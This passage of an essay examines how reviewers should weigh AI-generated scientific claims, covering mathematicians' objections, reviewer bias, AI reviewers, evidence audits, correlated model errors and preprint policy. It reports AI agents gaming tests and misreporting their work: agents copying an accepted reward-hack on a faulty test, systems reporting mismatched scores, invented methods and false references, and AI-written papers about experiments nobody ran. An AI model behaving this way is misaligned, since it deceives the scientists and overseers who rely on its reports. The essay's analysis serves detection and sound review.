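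Publicity then makes the company's verdict look widely shared. The mathematician Michael Harris warns of this in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), which says that both optimists and pessimists worry about claims that industry publicity amplifies and the media repeat uncritically. On Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich made a similar complaint about AI systems and the International Mathematical Olympiad, saying that "no one's handing medals to these companies". According to the University of Edinburgh, Harris co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians ask commercial AI developers to meet the standards expected of academic research.

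A company can reduce the problem by letting outsiders decide, as OpenAI did with its panel on Yang–Mills theory. It also gains some credibility when it publishes results that don't make its products look good.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

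The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to the companies' use of such problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is a means of reaching "conceptual understanding and insight", and mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the process that produces understanding. That process includes setting problems that develop students' skills, and years of talks and simplification that may end in a textbook. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without taking time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work properly, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. They still write that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine study in mathematics.

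A threat to their status may well have influenced some of the signatories, since mathematicians often win Fields Medals by solving famous problems, and AI has made that a much less exclusive skill. But this doesn't refute their complaints, which concern the companies' aims, haste and handling of credit. Outsiders can check some of these. Later that autumn, for example, the Yang–Mills panel found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. The signatories do not dispute the proofs, so their declaration is not evidence that an AI proof is wrong.

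Terence Tao, the best-known signatory, could also be accused of bias whether he praises AI or criticizes it. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier. A critic could cite the video to discount his praise of AI, or his profession to discount his criticism.

The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures by 16 September, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have always differed in temperament over whether understanding serves problem-solving or the other way round, and that the declaration seems to treat one temperament as the right one. He also discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and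 free access to its best models, but says the company has never paid him. He runs a group in Cambridge that studies how humans prove theorems in order to teach computers to do it. He thinks this work gives him more reason to be biased against AI than towards it, because language models have removed one of the group's main purposes.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further replies, including one from Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind. Nguyen argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that a machine's checked proofs simply add more of them. Nguyen compares the skill of solving hard problems with finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by GPS. The declaration criticises Nguyen's employer, among other companies, but a reader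 can judge the comparison without knowing that. It holds for people who only want the answer, but works less well for students, who may learn from a problem they never solve. Gowers describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, failing, and discovering a useful property of sequences along the way.

The other reply, by the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, accepts that understanding matters more than results but blames mathematics as well as the companies. Universities have long rewarded people for publishing many papers, and Doğan finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies but disputes that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, heard when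 looking for a job that people did not hire women. In 1958 the Fields committee passed over its favourite candidate partly because he seemed not to need the encouragement. Pachter's history gives good reason to doubt that mathematicians always judge one another on merit but, as Pachter acknowledges, it doesn't weaken the complaint about the companies.

### Are AI reviewers more neutral?

An AI reviewer has no career to protect and no friends among the authors, but it can still have consistent biases. Even if it is neutral, it may judge papers poorly.

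*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one, and a model has to pick the one they preferred. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

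Guessing would score 50%, with a standard deviation of about five points on 92 pairs, so 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, these results can't show that judgement is getting worse, but they give no sign that it improves as models get better at mathematics.

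The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, which they may not be. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Models and researchers disagreed less when the two proposals addressed different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 such pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers the question when both address the same one. Two of the test's three authors work at Anthropic and the third was on its fellowship programme, so it is to the test's credit that they published a poor result for Anthropic's own model, although it was also the best result of any model they tested.

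An AI reviewer may be biased towards its own work. In the November trial at Epoch AI described earlier, models preferred their own output to better human work. A system's ranking of its own ideas may not mean much either. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. A separate agent then attempted all 415, and three other models judged the results. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first.

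Using a second company's model as the reviewer removes literal self-preference, but the two models may share the same taste. *TIGER* (2026) trained predictors to guess which of two research ideas a particular judge would choose. The judges were three language models and two PhD researchers:

| Predictor trained on the choices of | Predicts Gemini 3.7 | Predicts Haiku | Predicts researcher 1 | Predicts researcher 2 |
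|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 | 92% | 91% | 60% | 53% |
| Haiku | 91% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
| Researcher 1 | 71% | 72% | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 60% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

A predictor trained on the choices of Anthropic's Haiku predicted those of Google's Gemini almost as well as Haiku's own, and the reverse was also true. Neither predictor predicted the second researcher's choices well. Two people are too few to represent human taste, but a panel of models from different companies could agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work. In the terms of the second witness, one model may be likely to follow the other even though they never communicate.

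Authors can also write for an AI reviewer. *BadScientist* (2025) had an AI system write persuasive papers about experiments that nobody had run, then gave them to language models to review. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Newer models may be harder to fool than these 2025 reviewers, but AI authors are also more capable now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

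Even a reviewer that nobody could fool would change what authors do. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) surveys 23 papers that propose automated signs of good research, such as preregistration, statistical significance or a result that survives many changes of analysis. Once a reviewer uses such a sign to decide which papers get attention, authors have a reason to produce it and to neglect qualities the reviewer can't measure, such as better theory. In a hypothetical example, 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones have some feature, so finding it triples the odds that a paper is sound. If authors learn to add the feature and 80% of unsound papers come to have it, finding it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

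Hullman would let AI check for plagiarism, fake citations and results that the paper's own code does not reproduce. A paper that fails such a check has a problem, though passing doesn't make it good. Ranking papers by other signs of quality is riskier. For example, a finding may hold up in every analysis because all the analyses use the same contaminated data. The previous sections recommended several of these measures, including publishing the results of all reasonable analyses. Hullman warns that the share of analyses that support a claim is not the probability that it is true, and experts disagree about which analyses are reasonable.

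The argument is weaker where faking a sign of good work is as hard as doing the work. An author can easily add a preregistration to a weak study, but good writing can't make a false effect appear in someone else's new data.

### Matching the remedy to the motive

Hiding the authors' names from reviewers deals with loyalty, rivalry and deference, and good evidence supports it. Huber and colleagues call it a minimum requirement for unbiased review. But it removes only the motives that depend on the name. Mahoney's referees didn't know who had written the paper, and they still marked it down when they disliked its results. Hiding names is also sometimes impossible or unhelpful. No one could have disguised the origin of a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a bird committee that hid the observer's name to prevent prejudice would also be unable to consider the observer's track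 record.

When reviewers care which way a result comes out, hiding the result is the better remedy. The referees who saw no results, of whom there were only 14, rated the paper about as highly as those who saw results they liked. This remedy is easy to apply to an AI research system. Reviewers could approve or reject its plan before it runs the analysis, and agree to publish an approved study whatever it finds.

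Private first votes protect against loyalty and fear of a senior colleague. In *TASTE*, researchers scored proposals alone before discussing them. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% for scores given before it and 68% for confident scores given afterwards. Part of that gain comes from dropping the less confident scores, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong. But some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct without anyone giving in to a colleague.

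Declaring interests is easy, but the evidence that it changes verdicts is weak. In a randomised trial published in the *BMJ* in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed the authors' declared conflicts of interest to some reviewers at a medical journal but not others. The disclosures made no clear difference to the reviewers' ratings. A stricter approach is to exclude people who have an interest. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that people often dismiss such warnings as company hype, a charge that the signatories' independence helps to answer. The rule kept out Tao, who supported the letter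 but had collaborated with the industry. It did not remove every interest, since all the signatories belong to a profession that AI threatens.

Published reasons let outsiders check a verdict without guessing at motives, as they could when the WMO invalidated the Libyan temperature record. They reveal bias less well, because a biased reviewer will usually give respectable reasons. The behaviourists' low marks for methods would have looked like ordinary criticism to anyone who didn't know that other referees had given the same methods high marks. To detect bias, somebody has to compare reasons across many cases, which California's open files would allow.

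Term limits address the fear of admitting an old mistake, since a new member has no past votes to defend. The evidence for them is mostly anecdotal, and they remove people who know the subject well. Jimmy Steele helped write both the analysis that supported the Druridge Bay curlew record and the review that led to its removal, so some people can reverse their own verdicts without being replaced.

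Paying people to find errors gives at least one reader a reason to look hard. The behaviourists found the impossible group sizes much more often when they wanted the paper to be wrong, which is indirect evidence that this would work. The reward for finding an error should depend on others being able to confirm it, because a reviewer paid for every objection would raise many. Readers who find nothing should also be paid, or nobody will check the work that looks sound.

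Claimants and critics can also agree on a test before either side knows the result. Neither has to be impartial, as long as both commit to what would count against them. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of consciousness researchers, published in *Nature* the results of experiments that supporters of two rival theories had helped design. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, though supporters kept defending their theories. In the woodpecker dispute, the two sides could have agreed in 2005 on how to film fleeing pileated woodpeckers with the same kind of camera, and on how close a match would discount the Arkansas video. Collinson's comparison came two years later, after both sides had defended their positions in *Science*.

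## What standard should an AI system's claim have to meet?

Even unbiased reviewers have to decide how much evidence to ask for. They could hold an AI research system's claim to the same standard as a person's or to a stricter one. They could also ignore who made the claim and base the standard on how improbable it is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The same, stricter, or set by the claim

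The case for equal treatment is that good evidence is equally good whoever supplies it, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for research papers that makes no distinction between human and machine authors. A stricter rule for AI would also be easy to evade, because authors can leave out any mention of the AI, so the rule would mainly affect the few who disclose it. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* cites research in which up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of language model use, while only 1% of 200 papers checked by hand disclosed any.

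Reviewers of human work rely on a lot of information that isn't in the paper. If a chemist reports using a certain method, they assume the chemist used it, partly because the chemist was there and partly because lying about it could end a career. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent replaced a difficult method with a simpler one and described the change as an improvement. The same statement about methods can therefore be weaker evidence when an AI system writes it.

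Supporters of a stricter standard point out that AI output is quick to produce, fluent and hard to question. Someone who would need two years to develop an idea has good reason to drop it early if it looks weak. An AI system can write up every idea it has, so a smaller share of its papers may be right even if its ideas are as good as a person's. Fluent writing makes the weak papers harder to spot. When Meng and colleagues had an automated reviewer rate 75 AI-written papers from 1 to 4, the five systems averaged between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity but only 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. AI systems are also harder to question. A reviewer who asks a chemist why three samples are missing may learn the reason, but a language model's answer may be a guess made on the spot, and the version that did the work may no longer be available.

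These are good reasons to doubt a claim, but they don't justify a higher threshold. The ease of producing claims lowers the base rate, and hidden substitutions lower the likelihood ratio, so both already reduce the odds that the claim is true. A reviewer who reduces the odds and then also raises the threshold counts the same worry twice. A higher threshold for every AI claim would also mean requiring extra evidence for routine results.

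The remaining option is the acceptance rule from the first section, which compares the odds that a claim is true with the harm of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Reviewers seldom know these numbers, and one who dislikes AI can hide that bias by guessing a low base rate. The rule also has to take some account of authorship, because who or what did the work affects how likely the evidence is to be wrong. It still seems the best of the three standards, as long as authorship affects only the odds and reviewers state the base rate they assumed.

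For a computer-checked theorem, the choice among the three approaches hardly matters, because all of them require that a kernel accept the proof and that somebody confirm that the formal statement is the right one. Lean's developers recommend extra precautions for AI proofs, but these take little computer time and reject no sound proof.

The approaches differ more over a drug target, a molecule in the body that a drug might act on to treat a disease. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that collaborating laboratories have confirmed some of an AI system's proposed targets in vitro, meaning outside a living body. Suppose one proposed target in 20 would lead to a working drug, and a laboratory test passes 80% of the good targets and 20% of the bad ones. A target that passes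 then has a 17% chance of being good, which is high enough to justify a study in mice but far too low to justify a large trial in patients. Under equal treatment, a journal might publish the target after one such test, and under a stricter rule it might wait until an outside laboratory had repeated the work, but neither approach establishes which further studies the result justifies.

Claims of new materials are the hardest case for holding AI and human researchers to the same standard, because ordinary peer review has already failed there. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a published correction to a well-known result in autonomous materials discovery, apparently the A-Lab's. The correction describes the "novel" compounds as new to the prediction platform, not to science, and removes one that had leaked from the training data. A stricter rule for AI might have caught this, but so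 would a rule based on the type of claim. Predicted compounds often resemble known materials, so the evidence has to rule those materials out whether a robot or a chemist made the sample.

### What should come with an empirical claim

Whatever the threshold, reviewers need evidence they can inspect to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. An AI system's empirical claim should come with its raw data, the code that processed them, a trace from each statement to its source, and an account of what people contributed to the work. It should also include the run logs and advance plans discussed earlier. A theorem needs much less because the proof itself is the evidence.

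Raw data let other people reach a different conclusion, as Palgrave and Schoop did with the A-Lab's diffraction patterns. Such data are becoming harder to keep because some detectors now produce so much that software discards most of it before storage. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want the record to show what the software removed and why. The code has to be the version that ran, and the exact version of the language model has to be identified, since a developer may replace a model in the middle of a project.

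A trace links a statement such as "resistance fell to zero at 15 °C" to a particular line in an instrument's log. Recording these links is tedious for people, who usually remember roughly where a number came from, but an AI system can record each one as it writes.

Human help changes what the reviewer is judging. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, argue that evaluation should cover the whole declared system, including its tools, memory and any people who materially affected the result. If a chemist picked the best of an AI's ten suggestions, the result is evidence about the AI and the chemist together. Yang and colleagues also include failed attempts and abandoned versions of the question in the record.

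### Science One and the Chain-of-Evidence audit

Google has built a system around this kind of trace. Meng and colleagues call it ScientistOne, while Google's July 2026 announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), calls it Science One. Its standard, Chain-of-Evidence, sorts claims into four types. A citation must lead to a real publication that the text describes accurately, a number to a recorded output, a method description to the code, and a conclusion to the claims that support it.

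Science One first reads up to 100 papers on its topic, so that every reference comes from a database and not from the model's memory. It then tries many solutions in parallel and logs their scores. When it drafts the paper, it tags each factual claim with the file or log line behind it, and a separate program compares each claim with that source before the paper is finished.

The team also wrote an audit that works on any system's papers. It reruns the code to see whether the reported score recurs, looks for solutions that break the rules of the task, searches for every reference in scholarly databases, and compares the described method with the code. The rule-breaking and method checks rely on majority votes among repeated runs of a language model. The team ran five systems on five problems in computer engineering, three times each, with the same underlying Gemini model:

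| System | Scores that recurred | Papers that broke task rules | References that don't exist | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

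The causes of these failures are more useful than the ranking of the systems. In four papers, AI Scientist v2 reported a score from a different experiment than the one whose code it submitted. One solution scored 22.79, but the paper gave 25.39. The part of AutoResearchClaw that writes the paper gets no information about how the code works, so it made up methods. The system's three false references were all the same wrong title, which it copied into three papers from a list a person had compiled by hand. Most of AI Scientist v2's rule-breaking came from how the Google team adapted it to these tasks, and the team advises leaving it out of comparisons on the rule-breaking and method checks.

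Google designed the standard, the audit and the winning system, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. People rechecked the problems that the first three checks flagged, but problems those checks missed could stay hidden. In one DeepScientist paper, two of five AI judges noticed a trick that broke the task's rules, but the audit counted the paper as clean because it required a majority.

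In Science One's only mismatch, the paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a simple routing procedure that used no language model. Meng and Pfister's announcement gives the same phrase as an example of what the rival systems did, which suggests that press releases would also benefit from a trace.

A paper can pass all four checks and still be wrong. The standard covers conclusions, but the audit doesn't test whether they follow from the results or whether the work is new. A faulty scoring program, like the one that misled Sakana, would give the same score again. The automated reviewer accepted only 6 of Science One's 15 papers, though that was more than for any other system. The audit is good at finding unsupported claims, but the reviewer must still judge how strong the support is for the rest.

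### Is a model's output evidence?

These checks all use evidence other than the model's own output, such as a log or a file. Sometimes the output is the only thing available. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn ask whether such an output is evidence or only a hypothesis that needs evidence. Their example is AlphaPot, an imaginary system trained on scans of ancient pottery to reconstruct broken pots. It does well on pots whose original shape is known. Archaeologists then give it a pot with missing pieces, and it produces a detailed reconstruction of the whole pot.

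A sceptic would call the reconstruction a prediction, because it only works out what the training scans already imply. Khosrowi and Finn reply that it is at least higher-order evidence, the philosopher Wendy Parker's term for evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who can't examine thousands of scans learns from the reconstruction that the scans favour a certain shape. Khosrowi and Finn also explore a bolder view, that a system which finds patterns nobody else can find produces new, "synthetic" evidence. They limit the argument to history and archaeology for now and don't think such evidence should ever end an inquiry.

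The strength of the evidence an AI system provides depends on how it performs in tests, and can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. If AlphaPot restores a handle to 90% of the test pots that had one and adds a handle to 5% of those that didn't, a reconstructed handle has a likelihood ratio of 18. That is useful evidence, however philosophers classify it. But if an archaeologist then finds that the reconstruction agrees with the intact pots AlphaPot was trained on, the agreement is not independent evidence, because the reconstruction already draws on those pots.

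Measuring how often a model is right requires known cases. There are no known room-temperature superconductors, so nobody can measure how often a model is right when it announces one. The more extraordinary the claim, the closer a model's unsupported assertion is to being just a hypothesis. The model's confidence doesn't help, and Yang and colleagues add that internal agreement isn't sufficient either.

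### Independent of which mistake?

A reviewer who wants more than the model's word will ask for an independent check. No check is independent in every respect, so the useful question is which mistakes it could expose:

| What differs from the original work | Mistake it can expose | Mistake it can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A chance pattern | A flaw in the analysis |
| Model family | A quirk of one model | An error common in the texts both learned from |
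| Institution | Selective reporting or fraud | A fault in a method that everybody uses |
| Instrument | A loose cable | An impure sample |
| Method | A false assumption in one technique | Faulty data that both techniques use |

OPERA's second run, for example, changed the data but not the clock.

Changing the model family is the easiest option, since it takes only a subscription, and it probably achieves the least. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, their average is only as good as that of

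n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent forecasters. With r at 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 forecasters, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

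Using a checker from a different model family does not guarantee independent errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used models from the Qwen and Gemma families and found that a checker from the other family shared just as many errors with the first model as one from the same family. A second model helped most when its errors overlapped least with the first one's. In that small study, this came from pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with a more decisive one. Reviewers should therefore measure the overlap on cases with known answers before they treat a second model's agreement as independent evidence.

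### Agents that copy a cheat

Agents that work together can also share mistakes because they read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

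Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

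We can treat these agents as witnesses. Suppose an agent always confirms a true result and, if it has seen only honest work, confirms a false one 4% of the time. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 25. If it has seen an accepted cheat and confirms a false result 94% of the time, the ratio is less than 1.1. By the corroboration calculation for birdwatchers, a large team that shares one record may be worth little more than a single witness. Comparing the agents' code might not reveal this shared influence, because in the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own version of the cheat.

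The figures won't apply everywhere, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test and a single OpenAI model supplied about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also seemed to depend on memory, since a new agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated about as often as usual. So a developer who wants several agents' results to count as separate pieces of evidence should start each agent fresh, without access to the others' results.

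### Can an AI system earn a track record?

A birdwatcher's skill changes slowly, so a record built over 20 years is still some evidence of current skill. A developer may replace a language model within months, and the new version can be better on average but worse at the task in question. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to treat models like instruments, with numbered versions that are tested before use and openly retired.

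The developer also chooses which results to publish. Suppose a company runs its system on 1,000 problems and gets 100 right. Its staff check the results and announce 50 of them, 45 of which are right. The announcements have a 90% success rate, while the system's own rate is 10%. The 90% track record depends on the company's screening, so it is some reason to trust the next announcement but almost none to trust what the system tells a scientist who uses it without that screening. Even this kind of record is often missing, since Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that several of the best-funded companies in the field had released little peer-reviewed validation.

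An AI system can build a track record faster than a person can. A birdwatcher might need decades to make the 3,000 checked identifications that would support a very low error rate. A developer can freeze a version of a system and test it on 3,000 problems in days, if others hold problems with known answers that the system has never seen. Some of these problems should be plausible false leads, because testing a system only on real discoveries doesn't show whether it can reject false ones. For both birdwatchers and AI systems, though, success on ordinary cases is weak evidence of reliability on claims of a kind that is almost never true.

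A public register would address selective publication. Developers would register each project when it starts, recording the question and the system's version, and add the outcome later, even if the project failed or the claim was withdrawn. Anyone could then count how many attempts it took to get a success. Leading medical journals have required advance registration of clinical trials since 2005 for much the same reason, though the results of many trials still go unreported.

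Companies would object that an early entry would reveal to competitors what they are working on. The register could keep the question sealed until the company announces a result or a fixed period ends. Volume is a harder problem, because a system that tests 10,000 compounds overnight shouldn't create 10,000 entries for people to read. One entry for the whole search, with the number of compounds tested and a link to the log, would be enough. Developers could still leave out projects that went badly, so the register would work only if journals or funders refused unregistered claims.

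### One claim from submission to reversal

Suppose an AI research system reports a compound that superconducts at 15 °C and normal pressure. A superconductor carries current without resistance and pushes out magnetic fields, and all the well-established ones need either severe cold or enormous pressure. The claim goes to a panel, which puts the prior odds at 1 to 10,000. It will accept the claim at 100 to 1, because other laboratories would spend years building on it. All the numbers here are invented:

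| Event | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system submits one sample with no resistance | 50 | 1 to 200 | Not proven |
| The same laboratory measures a second sample | 1.25 | 1 to 160 | Not proven |
| Laboratory A makes the compound and confirms it | 1,000 | 6 to 1 | Not proven |
| Laboratory B tries and fails | 0.5 | 3 to 1 | Not proven |
| Laboratory C confirms it | 40 | 125 to 1 | Accepted |
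| Laboratory D fails ten times with purer powder | about 1/1,000 | 1 to 8 | Withdrawn, not proven |

The first likelihood ratio comes from the system's log, in which about one in 50 of the other compounds gave the same reading because of a bad contact or an impurity. Without the log, the panel would have had to guess the ratio. The panel returns "not proven" and explains that the claim still needs a magnetic test and a sample made by somebody else. Even at odds of 1 to 200, a $50,000 replication is worth trying if missing a real superconductor would cost more than $10 million.

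The second sample adds almost nothing because it came from the same powder and furnace, and an impurity would probably recur. Laboratory A starts from the recipe, uses its own instruments and tests the magnetic behaviour too. The recipe is difficult, so a laboratory would succeed only half the time even if the claim is true, but a false claim would pass both tests only once in 2,000 tries. A success therefore multiplies the odds by 1,000. Laboratory B's failure only halves the odds, because a laboratory could easily fail even if the claim is true. Laboratory C bought its powder from the same supplier as A, and the panel thinks there is a 1 in 80 chance that one contaminant would mislead them both, so C's success multiplies the odds by only 40.

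The panel now accepts that the compound superconducts, but not the system's theory of why, which nobody has tested. The register lists every project that relies on the result.

A year later, Laboratory D uses purer powder and fails ten times. If the claim were true, a competent laboratory would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all ten times. D shows its competence by first making a known superconductor that is just as difficult to make. The odds that the claim is true fall to 1 to 8, so the panel withdraws its acceptance and notifies everyone on the list, but doesn't declare the claim false. Somebody should still check whether the contaminant is the real superconductor.

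A theory shouldn't be considered refuted because a claimed confirmation of it was withdrawn. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes how the astronomer Walter Adams claimed in 1924 to have confirmed a prediction of general relativity. His measurements were flawed, and critics held this against Einstein's theory for decades, but better experiments later supported the prediction.

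### Who checks, and who pays

A panel and four outside laboratories checked the superconductor claim, but most claims are checked by a few volunteers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Spending one full day checking each of that month's papers would occupy about 1,900 people full time for a month.

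Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers a month. Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers count towards the limit and objects that how much science enters the record now depends on moderators' free time. That is a fair description, and arXiv calls the limit a stopgap. The limit also restricts a careful author with three good papers more than a careless one with two bad ones. Large groups can probably avoid it, as telescoper (2026) points out, because it applies to the submitter, not the co-authors.

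Another arXiv rule bans authors for one year if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments. Research Information reported that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must then accept their later papers before they can submit them to arXiv. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026), in which authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, only some have to show peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. Co-authors who agreed to be listed usually share responsibility. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it on a large scale.

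SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director explained that it did so to relieve its moderators and write a policy (Cohen, 2026). Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI and don't allow an AI system to be an author. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite analyses which found that such policies have done little to reduce undisclosed AI writing. They also report invented citations, even in papers accepted at leading venues.

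These rules mostly concern carelessness and honesty. A false claim with real references and a disclosure statement would satisfy them, so they cannot replace the evidence package. Journals could require the package for any empirical claim an AI system makes. They could use software to rerun the code and look up the references, so these checks can scale with the number of papers.

Cornelio and colleagues explain that proof checkers like Lean won't settle most scientific claims, because the natural sciences have no agreed axioms. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright adds that the right test varies by field, from repeatable experiments in physics to clinical trials in medicine, and that laboratory work can't expand as fast as new ideas arrive. Venues therefore have to choose which claims get a full check, as the California committee does with birds. A journal could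 reserve outside replication for claims that are improbable and that other people want to build on.

Developers should pay for most of the independent testing, since they profit from the announcements and can produce claims far more cheaply than others can test them. But a laboratory that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to please that developer. The developer could instead pay into a fund whose managers choose the laboratory and publish whatever it finds. Universities and small companies would need public money for testing, because otherwise only rich developers could get their claims accepted.

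Cloud laboratories, where robots and technicians carry out experiments that customers send as code, might make replication cheaper. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that the first university cloud laboratory exists and that a US federal programme is building a test network of them. A fund could send the superconductor's recipe to two such laboratories, as long as neither was the one the AI system originally used.
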